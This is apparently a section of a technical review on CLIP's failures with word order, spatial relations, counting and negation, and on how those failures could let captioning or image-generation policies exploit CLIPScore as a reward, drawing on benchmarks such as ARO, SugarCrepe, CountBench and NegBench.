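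## Benchmark results on word order, spatial relations, counting and negation

Most tests of these weaknesses pair a picture with several captions, only one of them correct, and count the item as solved if the correct caption has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. Guessing would solve half the items with two captions and a quarter of those with four. CLIPScore ranks captions in the same order as the cosine, so on an unsolved item a wrong caption also gets the highest CLIPScore. Most of the results below are for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which Hessel and colleagues used for CLIPScore.

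The tests of word order, spatial relations and counting cover encoders released by 2023, and newer encoders may do better. The negation tests, published in 2025 and 2026, include some of these newer encoders.

### Swapped relations, swapped attributes and scrambled captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 items in four parts. Two parts use Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects, properties and relations. Each of the 23,937 relation items pairs a photograph with a sentence such as "the dog is behind the tree" and a copy with the objects swapped, "the tree is behind the dog". The 28,748 attribute items swap two properties instead, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". The photographs are cropped to show little besides the two objects.

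CLIP solved 62% of the attribute items, where guessing would solve 50%. On relations it reached 59% according to the paper's tables, but 63% according to its main text. The relation score is an average that weights every relation equally, whether it has ten items or several thousand. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the relation items, almost two thirds, and CLIP solved 49% of them. It averaged 61% on verbs, but solved only 47% of the items for "wearing", by far the most common verb.

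The other two parts of ARO test word order more broadly, with photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. Each photograph has its original caption and four rearrangements of the same words. For example, "Remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" or an ungrammatical sequence. CLIP scored the original caption above all four rearrangements on 46% of COCO items and 59% of Flickr30k items. Guessing would achieve 20%, so CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order.

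Winoground, an earlier benchmark, has 400 handmade cases in which the captions use the same words in a different order. Vision-language models scored around chance on it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that its cases also involve world knowledge and pragmatics, and that 400 are too few to measure each kind of difficulty separately. They cite Diwan and colleagues, who argue that many of the cases are hard for reasons unrelated to word order, such as unusual pictures or a need for common sense.

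NegCLIP, the version of CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions, did far better on ARO. It solved 81% of the relation items, 71% of the attribute items, 86% of the scrambled captions on COCO and 91% on Flickr30k. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell slightly, from 75% to 72%.

NegCLIP's gains were uneven across single relations. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 86% on verbs and from 47% to 99% on "wearing", but stayed at 50% on left and right. On "behind" it fell from 56% to 29%, so the model usually gave the higher score to the caption with the objects the wrong way round. Most of this drop probably comes from the fine-tuning data rather than the swapped captions, because a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO without them reached only 34%. NegCLIP would therefore reward a captioning policy for reversing "behind", even though its average accuracy on relations had risen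 by more than twenty points.

The pattern also suggests that NegCLIP learned to tell plausible captions from implausible ones. The text alone often reveals which caption is correct, since a man can wear a shirt but a shirt cannot wear a man. With "to the left of", both orders are equally plausible, so a model needs the image to identify the correct caption.

### Wrong captions that the text gives away

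*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two programs that never see the picture on ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList. One program, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Choosing the caption these programs rated higher beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. The three older benchmarks used rules to generate their wrong captions, which produced captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" and "olives and grapes inside a plate".

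For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense, then checked by hand that each one was wrong for its picture. For every item, they computed how much higher Vera and the grammar checker rated the correct caption than the wrong one, and they removed items until positive and negative differences were equally common. On the remaining 7,512 items, both programs scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

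The table gives the percentage of items solved by OpenAI's ViT-B/32 (151 million parameters), ViT-bigG-14 (2.5 billion parameters, trained on the public LAION data), and people.

| How the wrong caption differs | ViT-B/32 | ViT-bigG-14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object in place of the right one | 90.9 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Another attribute | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Another relation | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
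| Two objects exchanged | 61.4 | 62.2 | 99 |
| Two attributes exchanged | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| An extra object that is not there | 77.2 | 92.2 | 99 |
| An extra attribute that does not fit | 68.8 | 84.5 | 99 |

Models still have difficulty with exchanged words after the giveaways are removed. None of the 17 models solved more than 67.5% of the items with exchanged objects or more than 75% of those with exchanged attributes. Larger models did much better when the wrong caption contained a new word but hardly any better when it exchanged two objects, as expected of a score that mostly depends on which words are present. The last two rows also matter for captioning. ViT-B/32 scored the caption with an invented object higher than the correct caption in 23% of cases, and the caption with an invented attribute higher in 31%.

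NegCLIP, which is fine-tuned on captions with swapped words, improved less over ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe than on the older benchmarks. When tested on swapped words in a rebuilt version of those benchmarks, NegCLIP scored 94% and ordinary CLIP 72%. On SugarCrepe, NegCLIP scored 75% and ordinary CLIP 63%. Fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without the swapped captions raised its SugarCrepe score to 71%, so the swapped captions added only about 4 points. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the tuned models had largely learned to recognise artificial captions.

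When the score is used as a reward, this objection weakens the evidence of improvement more than the evidence of failure. A reward that scores a scrambled caption above the original is wrong about that pair, even if a grammar checker could easily have caught the error. But a captioning model trained on human text will make fluent mistakes far more often than it will write implausible sentences, such as one about grass eating horses, so SugarCrepe's captions are closer to what a policy might write. SugarCrepe leaves out scrambled captions, because they are very hard to make fluent, and negation, because the word "no" would have marked the wrong caption.

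### Left, right, on and under

Photographs from the web show mugs on tables much more often than under them, so a model can answer many questions about position by guessing the usual arrangement. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs to avoid this. Each of their 205 sets shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In about half of the sets, an object such as a mug is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the others, one object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another on a black tabletop. Each photograph comes with four captions that differ only in the preposition.

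Random guessing would solve 25% of the items, and people solved all 100 items in a sample. CLIP ViT-B/32 solved 31.0%, and the larger ViT-L/14 solved 26.1%. On two other sets of ordinary photographs, with two captions to choose from for each photograph, ViT-B/32 scored 47.4% and 46.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model got both photographs of an opposed pair right, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. Guessing independently on each photograph would succeed 6.3% of the time. CLIP succeeded on 0.5% of the pairs with furniture and 1.0% of those on the tabletop. A result so far below guessing must come from a regular pattern, and the researchers noticed that some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every picture. If "mug on the table" always scores higher than "mug under the table", the model gets one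 photograph of each pair right and the other wrong.

For a captioning policy, this means that the wrong caption gets the higher reward on half of the pictures. Training would push the policy towards the favoured preposition whatever the picture shows. For an image generator, training compares the scores of several pictures under one prompt. If a caption scores high with every picture, that advantage cancels out, and the comparison depends on whether the score also responds to the position of the objects.

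In one of the study's experiments, the researchers estimated each caption's average match with a large set of unrelated photographs and subtracted it from the caption's score. When they used COCO photographs for the averages, CLIP's success on the furniture pairs rose from 0.5% to 8.7%, while its accuracy on single photographs fell from 30.3% to 29.4%. Removing the fixed preference for certain captions thus left a score only slightly better than guessing.

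For comparison, Kamath and colleagues edited the photographs so that a single object was red, yellow, green or blue, and the four CLIP models they tried always picked the right colour out of the four. They then took the vector of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under a table, added that of a bowl under a table, and checked whether the result was closest to a bowl on a table. This worked for 9% of the prepositions and, in an equivalent test, for 61% of the colours. CLIP is therefore reliable on the colour of one object, but has trouble when a scene contains two objects of different colours.

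OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so the researchers looked for an explanation in LAION-2B, a public collection used to train similar models. Only 0.22% of its captions use one of the common spatial prepositions in a spatial sense, and "to the left of" occurs in about one caption in 200,000. Even then, it is often unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the left of the person in the picture. The word "background" is much more common, appearing in 0.84% of captions. On photographs with one object behind another, two CLIP models trained on LAION scored 52% when the captions said "behind" and 67% when they said "in the background", where guessing would score 50%. So the models have some knowledge of depth, but the word "behind" does not elicit it.

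Extra training has done little to fix the weakness. Fine-tuning CLIP on 300,000 examples built from ordinary photographs raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 14.6 points on average but lowered its accuracy on controlled photographs from 31.0% to 26.7%. Training on four million LAION captions with prepositions brought accuracy on the controlled photographs to 33.1%. When the training data also included a copy of each caption with the opposite preposition, the loss stayed around 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the copies, and the correct and reversed captions had about the same loss. The model could narrow the batch down to these two captions but could not learn which one was right. Larger versions of CLIP failed in the same way.

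These failures suggest that spatial relations are harder to repair than colours, which Koishigarina and colleagues repaired with only one additional matrix. The unsuccessful repairs that Kang and colleagues reported also concerned spatial relations. This kind of encoder may still be able to represent left and right, since the theory allows arrangements of vectors that would do so.

### Counting

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, which has 540 pictures of two to ten objects of one kind, 60 for each number. The captions come from the web, for example "three purebred chihuahuas running on the beach". Each picture also has eight false captions, which replace the correct number with each of the others in that range. Guessing among the nine captions would be right for 11% of the pictures. CLIP was right for 31.67%, and BASIC-S, another contrastive model, for 17.97%.

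CLIP's answers were off by 1.53 on average, counting correct answers as zero, so its wrong answers were off by about 2.2. Random wrong answers would be off by about 3.3, so the score carries some information about quantity. It would probably separate three dogs from nine better than three from four. BASIC's answers were off by 2.13 on average, hardly better than the 2.22 from answering "six" every time.

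The study attributes the weakness to the training data. Captions tend to give exact numbers only for small groups and to use "many" or "a group of" for larger ones. A search of the 400 million captions in LAION-400M found more than 158,000 examples where "two" matched the number of objects an automatic detector counted in the picture, but only around 100 for "ten". Even when a caption gives the correct number, that number is rarely needed to match the caption with its picture.

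To teach CLIP to count, the researchers fine-tuned it on web data mixed with pictures whose captions had passed the same kind of check. Each of these pictures also had a second caption with a wrong number. With **e** for the picture's vector, **t** for that of the correct caption and **t′** for that of the altered one, an additional loss was

−log [exp(**e**·**t**) / (exp(**e**·**t**) + exp(**e**·**t′**))]

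averaged over the counting examples. It falls as the correct caption pulls ahead of the altered one. Because the two captions differ only in the number, the model cannot lower this loss by recognising the objects.

CLIP's accuracy on CountBench rose to 75.93%, and its average distance from the correct number fell to 0.49. BASIC-S improved to 69.02% with the same method, so the gain was not limited to CLIP. Both parts of the method contributed. CLIP scored 44.26% with the checked captions alone, 49.81% with the additional loss and unchecked captions, and 32.94% with longer training on general web data.

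Training CLIP to count reduced its accuracy on other tasks only slightly. Its ImageNet accuracy was 64.06%, compared with 62.93% for the original model and 64.97% for the model trained longer on general data. The largest loss was on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, where accuracy fell from 45.23% to 37.69%, although general training alone also lowered it to 41.66%. The method only covers counts up to ten, and many of the pictures with high numbers are simple flat arrangements of icons or products, so the model may count less well in a crowded scene.

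The study then trained two versions of the image generator Imagen, one with the original CLIP's text encoder and one with the counting model's. On prompts asking for two to ten common objects, 50% of the pictures had the right number with the counting model's encoder, up from 20% with the original. The experiment used CLIP to encode the prompts, not as a reward, so it doesn't test what a policy would do when trained on the counting model's score.

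### Negation

Negation tests usually check whether an encoder can tell what a caption excludes. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which does this with about 79,000 items. In one item, a COCO photograph shows a person and no fork, and the correct caption mentions the person and states that there is no fork. One of the three wrong captions mentions a fork and states that there is no person, another only mentions a fork, and the third only states that there is no person.

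Guessing would solve 25% of such items. OpenAI's CLIP solved 39% of those on COCO, the best result among five versions of the same size. Two of the others, NegCLIP and CoN-CLIP, had been trained specifically for word order and negation respectively, but did no better. In the main results, a model with 632 million parameters did no better than one with 86 million, and two encoders with newer training methods, SigLIP and AIMv2, brought no improvement either. A table in the paper's appendix gives much lower totals, including 16.3% for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, with no explanation for the difference. In that table, the largest model scored 32.1% and the smallest of its family 24.3%, so the finding that size doesn't help is less secure than the finding that CLIP fails.

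CLIP does much worse when the correct caption says what is missing from a picture. On VOC2007, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of objects, it solved 82% of the items whose correct caption only named things in the picture, but 3% of those whose correct caption only said that something was absent. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models tended to choose a sentence denying something that was plainly there. Given a photograph of a motorbike without a rider, for example, such a model would choose "this image does not feature a motorbike" over "there is no person in this image". A score that ignores negation would produce this result, since "motorbike" matches the picture and "person" does not. Used as a reward function, it would almost always give a higher reward to the false denial than to the true one.

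The effect is milder in image retrieval. Alhamoud and colleagues added a phrase such as "there is no fork" to captions from COCO and measured how often the matching photograph appeared among the top five results. CLIP's success rate was 54.8% with the original captions and 48.0% with the extended ones. The rest of the caption still identifies the photograph in most cases, which hides errors in processing the added phrase. NegCLIP's success rate fell by 23.0 percentage points on pairs of generated images that differed in a single object.

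The multimodal model LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models on the four-way questions, although it uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. The encoder's output therefore contains enough information to answer many of the questions, and CLIP's errors come largely from how it handles the text. This is also a reason not to assume that multimodal judges share CLIP's failures with negation.

Negation is rare in training captions. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found words such as "no", "not" and "without" in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M. Many of those captions did not use the words to describe something missing from the picture. One caption for a photograph of ribs included the phrase "you will NOT fail with this technique". In a simple test with portraits, ViT-L/14 had to choose between a caption that named a feature, such as wearing glasses, and the same caption with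 "not" added. Its accuracy averaged 60.8% over 40 features, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What negation tuning gains and costs

Several groups have fine-tuned CLIP on captions with negation, and all report improvements on at least one test. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model to add mentions of absent objects to the captions of about 10 million pictures, and an object detector to check that the objects were absent. Fine-tuning on these captions raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 47.3%, and additional training on four-way questions like those in the test raised it to 54.4%. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same pictures with captions that lacked negation lowered its accuracy to 34.7%, so the gain came from the new captions.

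Fine-tuning on the plain captions alone would have raised CLIP's top-five success in ordinary search on COCO from 54.8% to 58.8%, but with the additional questions included it was 54.2%. Accuracy on the questions was highest, at 59.4%, when they were given all the weight. This suggests a trade-off between telling similar captions apart and matching pictures with texts in general.

Park and colleagues trained only the text encoder, on 229,000 pairs. Their model, NegationCLIP, scored 80.2% on a test of whether an object is present or absent, compared with 71.0% for CLIP. They also built a test that reverses the usual design by using one caption and two image patches. The caption describes one of two similar objects by something it lacks, and the model has to pick the right patch. Accuracy on this test rose less, from 57.7% to 64.1%, where guessing would score 50%. This result is more relevant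 to rewards for image generators, which also compare pictures under one prompt. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by one point.

A high score on one negation test can also come from a shortcut. CoN-CLIP was trained on CC-Neg, where every caption with a negation is false. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 99.70% of the items in CC-Neg's own test correctly, but only 25.70% of NegBench's COCO questions, which is about chance level. Alhamoud and colleagues had earlier plotted the text vectors and found that CoN-CLIP placed all negated captions close together, whatever object they excluded, which probably explains these results. A reward based on such an encoder might teach a captioning policy to avoid the word "no" even where it would be true.

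Reports differ on how this training affects ImageNet accuracy. Xiao and colleagues measured 53.9% for CLIP and 51.0% for CoN-CLIP, whereas Park and colleagues measured a rise from 62.0% to 63.1%. The different baselines show that the two groups ran the test differently. Xiao and colleagues' own method does not change CLIP's weights. It adds a small network that estimates which concept a caption excludes, then subtracts a share of the picture's similarity to that concept from the ordinary score. It solved 96.56% of the CC-Neg items and 34.51% of the COCO questions, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The COCO result is not comparable with the 39% for CLIP above, because Xiao and colleagues report 10.2% for NegCLIP on these questions, whereas Alhamoud and colleagues report 28.6% in their main results.

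Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, explains why tuning for negation transfers poorly. The negated captions in CC-Neg negate things that are in the picture, so training pushes them away from their pictures, whereas Park and colleagues' captions negate things that are absent, so training pulls them closer. In Xu's tests, a model trained for one of these tasks could do worse than the original CLIP on the other. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' test with two image patches, where CoN-CLIP scored 55.5% and plain CLIP scored 57.7%. Xu trained on both tasks together, changing only the early layers of the text encoder, and reports improvements on both without a loss in ordinary search.

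### From wrong choices to training signals

Accuracy shows which caption scored higher, but not by how much. CLIP multiplies cosines by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so if it gives the wrong caption of a pair a probability of 80%, the two cosines differ by only ln 4 / 100, or about 0.014. The corresponding difference in CLIPScore is 0.035, which has little effect on a self-critical update, but its effect on a GRPO update isn't necessarily small. An accuracy of 50% may come from tiny differences in random directions, or from large ones that favour the wrong caption on half of the items. The paired photographs of Kamath and colleagues can reveal a fixed preference for one caption, but not its strength.

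These tests don't involve a policy. Researchers create the incorrect captions, mostly by editing correct ones, and a captioning model may almost never generate some of them. But it may well confuse left with right, or write "four" when there are five objects, often enough for the reward to affect how often it makes these mistakes. Training can also lead the model to wordings that appear in no benchmark because researchers had no reason to think of them.

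## What raises and lowers CLIPScore when a caption is edited

Benchmarks of CLIP's encoders show which caption in a set scores highest, but seldom which part of the wording changed the score. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore itself by changing one property of the caption at a time. They ran the same tests on PAC-S and UMIC, two other scores that need no reference captions. PAC-S is a scaled cosine like CLIPScore, but its version of CLIP had extra training on selected picture-caption pairs. UMIC uses a different kind of network.

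### Captions from questions and from templates

Most of the captions came from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with human answers. The language model GPT-J turned each question and its answer into a statement, such as "The color of the grass is brown." Changing the answer changes only a word or two of the statement.

The main test used wrong answers from ALBEF, a model trained first to write captions and then to answer questions about pictures. These answers are usually plausible. For example, such a model might answer "red" when asked the color of a person's yellow trousers because there is a red car in the picture.

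For tests on the number and size of objects, Ahmadi and Agrawal put object labels from COCO into a template to make sentences like "There is a pizza."

Neither kind of sentence reads like an ordinary caption, and the conversion introduced some errors. Five workers checked 2,000 of the converted statements, and a majority judged 255 of them faulty. The study is therefore better evidence of how the score responds to a particular change than of how often the score would be wrong for a real model's captions.

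Ahmadi and Agrawal also rescaled the scores in each experiment, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

This rescaling doesn't change any rankings, but a score of 0.45 in one experiment isn't equivalent to 0.45 in another. All CLIPScores from the study below are rescaled this way.

### Wrong answers, negation and shuffled words

The main test used 38,383 pairs of statements. In each pair, one statement gave the true answer to a question and the other gave ALBEF's wrong answer. CLIPScore failed to rank the true statement higher in 46.34% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Majority votes of five people failed in 15.4% of the 2,000 pairs they judged.

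In a sample of 100 "wrong" answers, about 10% were actually right. If CLIPScore favored the "wrong" answer in half of such pairs, its error rate on the other pairs would still be about 46%.

The result is far worse than the 87% accuracy that Hessel and colleagues reported for captions with one wrong noun phrase. Many of the answers here are colours, numbers or brands instead of objects, and the wrong answers often fit something else in the picture.

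The table groups the study's results for false or broken captions by what they would mean for training. The rows on colour, time, number and brand come from a separate experiment, described below.

| Change to the caption | Average before | Average after | Pairs ranked wrongly | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF's wrong answer | 0.479 | 0.468 | 46% | Close to indifference |
| Negation of a true statement | 0.457 | 0.450 | 41% | Close to indifference |
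| Words in random order | 0.469 | 0.450 | 34% | Weak preference for the correct caption |
| Plausible but wrong colour, time, number or brand | 0.501 | 0.474 | not reported | Preference for the correct caption on average |
| Visible object in place of the colour, time, number or brand | 0.501 | 0.526 | not reported | Wrong preference |

"Close to indifference" describes the average. Single pairs are seldom tied, and if the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn it.

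The negation result may hide such a pattern. Ahmadi and Agrawal started from yes/no questions, so the true statement contains a "not" whenever the right answer is "no", but they did not report the two kinds of question separately. On NegBench, CLIP failed mostly when the correct caption said something was absent, so the 41% could be an average of few errors on "yes" questions and many on "no" questions.

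Counting is harder to classify. On "how many" questions, ALBEF's wrong answers had an average CLIPScore of 0.475 and its right answers 0.468, so a higher score did not indicate a correct count. The gap doesn't establish that miscounting raises the score, because the wrong and right answers were to different questions about different pictures. ALBEF may have miscounted more often in crowded scenes whose captions score higher for another reason.

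### More objects and larger objects

Ahmadi and Agrawal took 19,412 photographs with at least three labelled objects, picked three of the objects in each photograph at random, and wrote sentences naming one, two or all three. They then shuffled the words of each sentence.

| Objects named | Correct order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 |
| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 |

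A caption that named three objects but had its words shuffled scored higher than a correct sentence that named two. Naming the third object raised the score by 0.049, while shuffling the longer sentence lowered it by only 0.021. A captioning model could therefore earn a higher reward by adding an object, even if that made the caption ungrammatical.

The gains also shrink about as much as the additive account of CLIP's vectors predicts. If a picture's vector is the sum of k object vectors at right angles, and the caption's vector is the sum of m of them, their cosine is √(m/k). Going from two objects to three should then add (√3 − √2)/(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.77 times as much as going from one to two. The measured ratio is 0.049/0.063 ≈ 0.78, and the rescaling does not affect it. The match may be partly luck, since it rests on a single ratio and PAC-S, which is also a cosine, gives 0.95.

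A preference for more complete captions is not a fault in itself. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) rated captions of 500 photographs separately for accuracy and for coverage of important content. They found that CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than text-only measures did because it was more sensitive to coverage. Their rules also deducted half a point for needlessly long captions and at least as much for broken sentences, but the captions were so fluent that the average fluency penalty was only about 0.01. Agreement with these ratings is therefore almost no evidence of how a score treats bad grammar.

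*Probing Cross-modal Semantics Alignment Capability from the Textual Perspective* (Ma, Zong and colleagues, 2022) tested ungrammatical captions on 5,000 COCO photographs. They took the nouns from fluent machine-written captions and put them into the template "a image image of … near a … near a …". The average cosine rose from 0.278 to 0.286, which is a rise of 0.02 in CLIPScore. Scores hardly changed when they kept the nouns and replaced all the other words with random ones, but wrong nouns lowered scores sharply. Scores also rose as captions grew from three nouns to seven. Some of the extra nouns were near-synonyms, such as "person", "guy" and "man", so part of this gain may come from naming the same thing again.

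Ma and colleagues modelled the template on captions from a policy trained on CLIP's score, so its bad grammar was not random. Randomly shuffling a caption lowers CLIPScore on average, but particular ungrammatical wordings raise it, and training a policy on the score can find them.

CLIPScore also tends to be higher when a caption names an object that takes up a larger area of the photograph. Across 24,610 photographs, sentences naming a large object averaged 0.434, and those naming a small one averaged 0.396. For one photograph, "There is a knife" scored 0.460, "There is a pizza" scored 0.632, and the scrambled "A there pizza is" scored 0.664. Both objects were in the picture, so the bias exists even among true captions.

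Ahmadi and Agrawal caution that they did not control for salience. A large object in a photo, such as a pizza, is often also the subject, so a good caption should name it.

Computer-drawn scenes avoid this problem because the researcher decides which object is large. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) made scenes of one large object and several small ones, four in total, and looked for the single-object picture whose CLIP vector was closest to each scene's. With OpenAI's CLIP, the large object accounted for 65% of the matches and each small one for between 9% and 17%. Size therefore seems to affect the image vector even when no photographer has chosen the subject. This test compared pictures with pictures, but when COCO photographs were compared with object names, the name of the largest object also accounted for 51% of matches.

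Abbasi and colleagues found a related bias in the text encoder. The vector of a caption listing four objects was closest to that of the first object in 50% of cases and the fourth in 7%. They then had CLIP choose between a correct COCO caption and one with a wrong object. When the correct caption began with the largest object and the error also came at the beginning, CLIP was right 63.5% of the time. When the largest object and the error both came at the end, it was right 26.4% of the time. The second test needed some awkward rewording of the correct captions, which may explain part of the drop. The results still suggest that a captioning model is penalized less for a mistake late in a sentence than for one at the start.

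### False details that raise the score

Replacing the true answer in a caption with the name of an object in the picture can raise CLIPScore, even when the new caption makes no sense. Ahmadi and Agrawal tested this on 23,841 statements about colours, times, numbers and brands. For one photograph, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the true caption, with "brown", scored 0.405. Over all the statements, the nonsensical versions averaged 0.526 and the true ones 0.501.

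Ahmadi and Agrawal conclude that the scores are less sensitive to implausibility than to errors about what the picture shows. But random answers, such as "The color of the grass is grill", were also implausible, and they had the lowest average score, 0.458. The giraffe caption scores well because the picture contains a giraffe.

A policy that starts from fluent captions may well add a believable but false detail, though it will rarely write nonsense such as "grass is giraffe". Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested how CLIP scores such details in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They added one wrong object or relation to a short, correct description from a COCO caption, such as "a dog". Across 509 pairs in which they had checked by hand that the addition was false, CLIP gave the short, correct description the higher score only 34.0% of the time.

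The figure was 40.2% for false objects and 27.8% for false relations. It may be lower for relations because the false ones still named a second object that was in the picture. For example, if elephants stand near a log, "elephants away from the log" states the wrong relation but adds a correct mention of the log.

On the additive account, an absent object should lower the cosine, because its vector is at right angles to everything in the picture. Believable false objects do not follow this rule, probably because they belong to the same setting as the objects that are present. Length alone does not explain the effect either. In the 34.0% of pairs where the false detail lowered the score, a true detail raised it only a little more than half the time. Whether an added detail raises the score therefore depends largely on something other than its truth.

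Kargi and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP by contrasting phrases from each caption with slightly altered, false versions. Accuracy rose to 76.4%, so the weakness can largely be repaired, although average image classification accuracy fell from 63.6% to 59.9%.

### UMIC and shuffled captions

Shuffling fooled UMIC in only 9.18% of cases, compared with 34.32% for CLIPScore and 43.05% for PAC-S. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, had trained it for this. They started from UNITER, a network that processes the picture and the words together instead of turning each into a separate vector. For every correct caption X they used four wrong ones X̂: one with replaced keywords, one from another picture, one with repeated or missing words, and one with the words in random order. The loss for each wrong caption was

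max(0, 0.2 − (S(X) − S(X̂)))

where S is the score. The loss reaches zero once the correct caption leads by 0.2.

However, UMIC did no better than CLIPScore on ALBEF's mistakes, where it failed in 45.99% of pairs, or on negated captions, where it failed in 44.24%. None of the four kinds of wrong caption used to train it targeted negation. Its keyword replacements were random words of the same part of speech, which are much easier to spot than ALBEF's plausible errors. The protection seems to extend little beyond the kinds of error used in training. UMIC also scored captions with one, two and three objects about equally, at 0.205, 0.212 and 0.195, and it favoured small objects over large ones. Its network also differs from CLIP's, so the comparison cannot show how much of its resistance to shuffling comes from training on wrong captions.

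Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* that captioning models trained with UMIC as the reward still wrote repeated phrases, so a good result on shuffled captions does not make UMIC a safe reward.

### A prediction for captioning models

A captioning model trained only on CLIPScore should learn to name more of the objects in a picture, especially the large and easily visible ones, and to neglect grammar. Each extra object raises the score, though by less each time, and bad grammar lowers it only slightly. If the model has a length limit, it can raise its score by dropping the words that connect the objects. Mentioning the largest object first should also raise the score.

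The captions are also likely to include plausible but false details. Relations between objects are particularly at risk of being wrong, because stating a false relation can add a mention of another visible object. These tests give less reason to expect a particular error in colours, numbers or negation.

How far a policy goes in this direction depends on the captions it writes at the start and on how else it is trained. A second reward for fluency could outweigh the small gain from broken grammar. It would do much less to prevent false details, because a sentence about a dog on a skateboard is just as fluent when the image has no skateboard.

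## Choosing or adjusting images by score without training a model

Two methods use a score to choose or adjust a generator's images without changing its weights. In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N pictures for a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In gradient ascent, a program adjusts a picture, or the numbers the generator makes it from, in the direction that raises the score. Both methods show the effect of the score more clearly than training does, because the result of training also depends on the learning rate, the length of training and any penalty for moving away from the original model.

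Selecting the highest-scoring of N images, for different values of N, should show whether a score is unrelated to object position or tends to be higher when the positions are wrong. Suppose a generator places the objects correctly in a quarter of its images. If the score is unrelated to position, the selected image will also be correct a quarter of the time, whatever N is. If correct images tend to score higher, that share rises with N, and if incorrect images do, it falls.

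### The best of 195 images

In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) ran such a test with Infinity-2B, which generates an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. They generated 195 images per prompt and kept the best one under each of several scores. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark about combining objects and properties, and its automatic graders then rated the chosen images from 0 to 1.

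| Score used for selection | Position | Number | Colour | Shape | Texture | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| CLIPScore | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| ImageReward | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

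Selecting images by CLIPScore improved colour, shape, texture and number but left position at 0.26. LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal judge, reached 0.36 on position with the same number of images to choose from, so the generator's limits cannot fully explain CLIPScore's result. For at least some prompts, better arranged images were available and CLIPScore did not select them.

This is the pattern we would expect from indifference. It also fits the tests of CLIP's encoders, which were reliable on the colour of a single object, carried some information about quantity, and were close to chance on left and right. ImageReward did hardly better on position, so the weakness is not limited to plain CLIP scores.

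An average can stay flat when selection improves results for some prompts and worsens them for others. If images with the usual arrangement tend to score higher, selecting by score would help with "a mug on a table" and hurt with "a mug under a table". Riise and colleagues did not report results for common and unusual arrangements separately.

On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, selecting by CLIPScore from 195 pictures lowered the average aesthetic score from 6.06 to 5.88, and selecting from 390 lowered it to 5.83. This drop indicates that among pictures of the same prompt, the less attractive ones tended to have slightly higher CLIPScores. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with plain CLIP by using each to choose the best of 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts. The picture chosen using PickScore had the higher aesthetic score for 68.5% of the prompts.

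However, the aesthetic predictor has its own bias. It ignores the prompt, and selecting by it lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.68. Some of the loss from selecting by CLIPScore may therefore come from choosing plainer pictures that match the prompt.

Riise and colleagues also pushed CLIPScore higher by using it at each of the 13 stages of generation. The program tries several continuations, finishes a picture from each, and builds on those whose finished pictures score highest. Simple selection from 390 pictures had raised CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.80 and ImageReward, which was not used to choose the pictures, from 0.94 to 1.09. Greedy search, which keeps one candidate per stage, reached a CLIPScore of 0.85 and an ImageReward of 1.08. Beam search, which keeps several, reached 0.86 and 1.16. Raising CLIPScore beyond what simple selection achieved thus improved ImageReward less than simple selection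 had, or not at all.

### Automatic graders and human ratings

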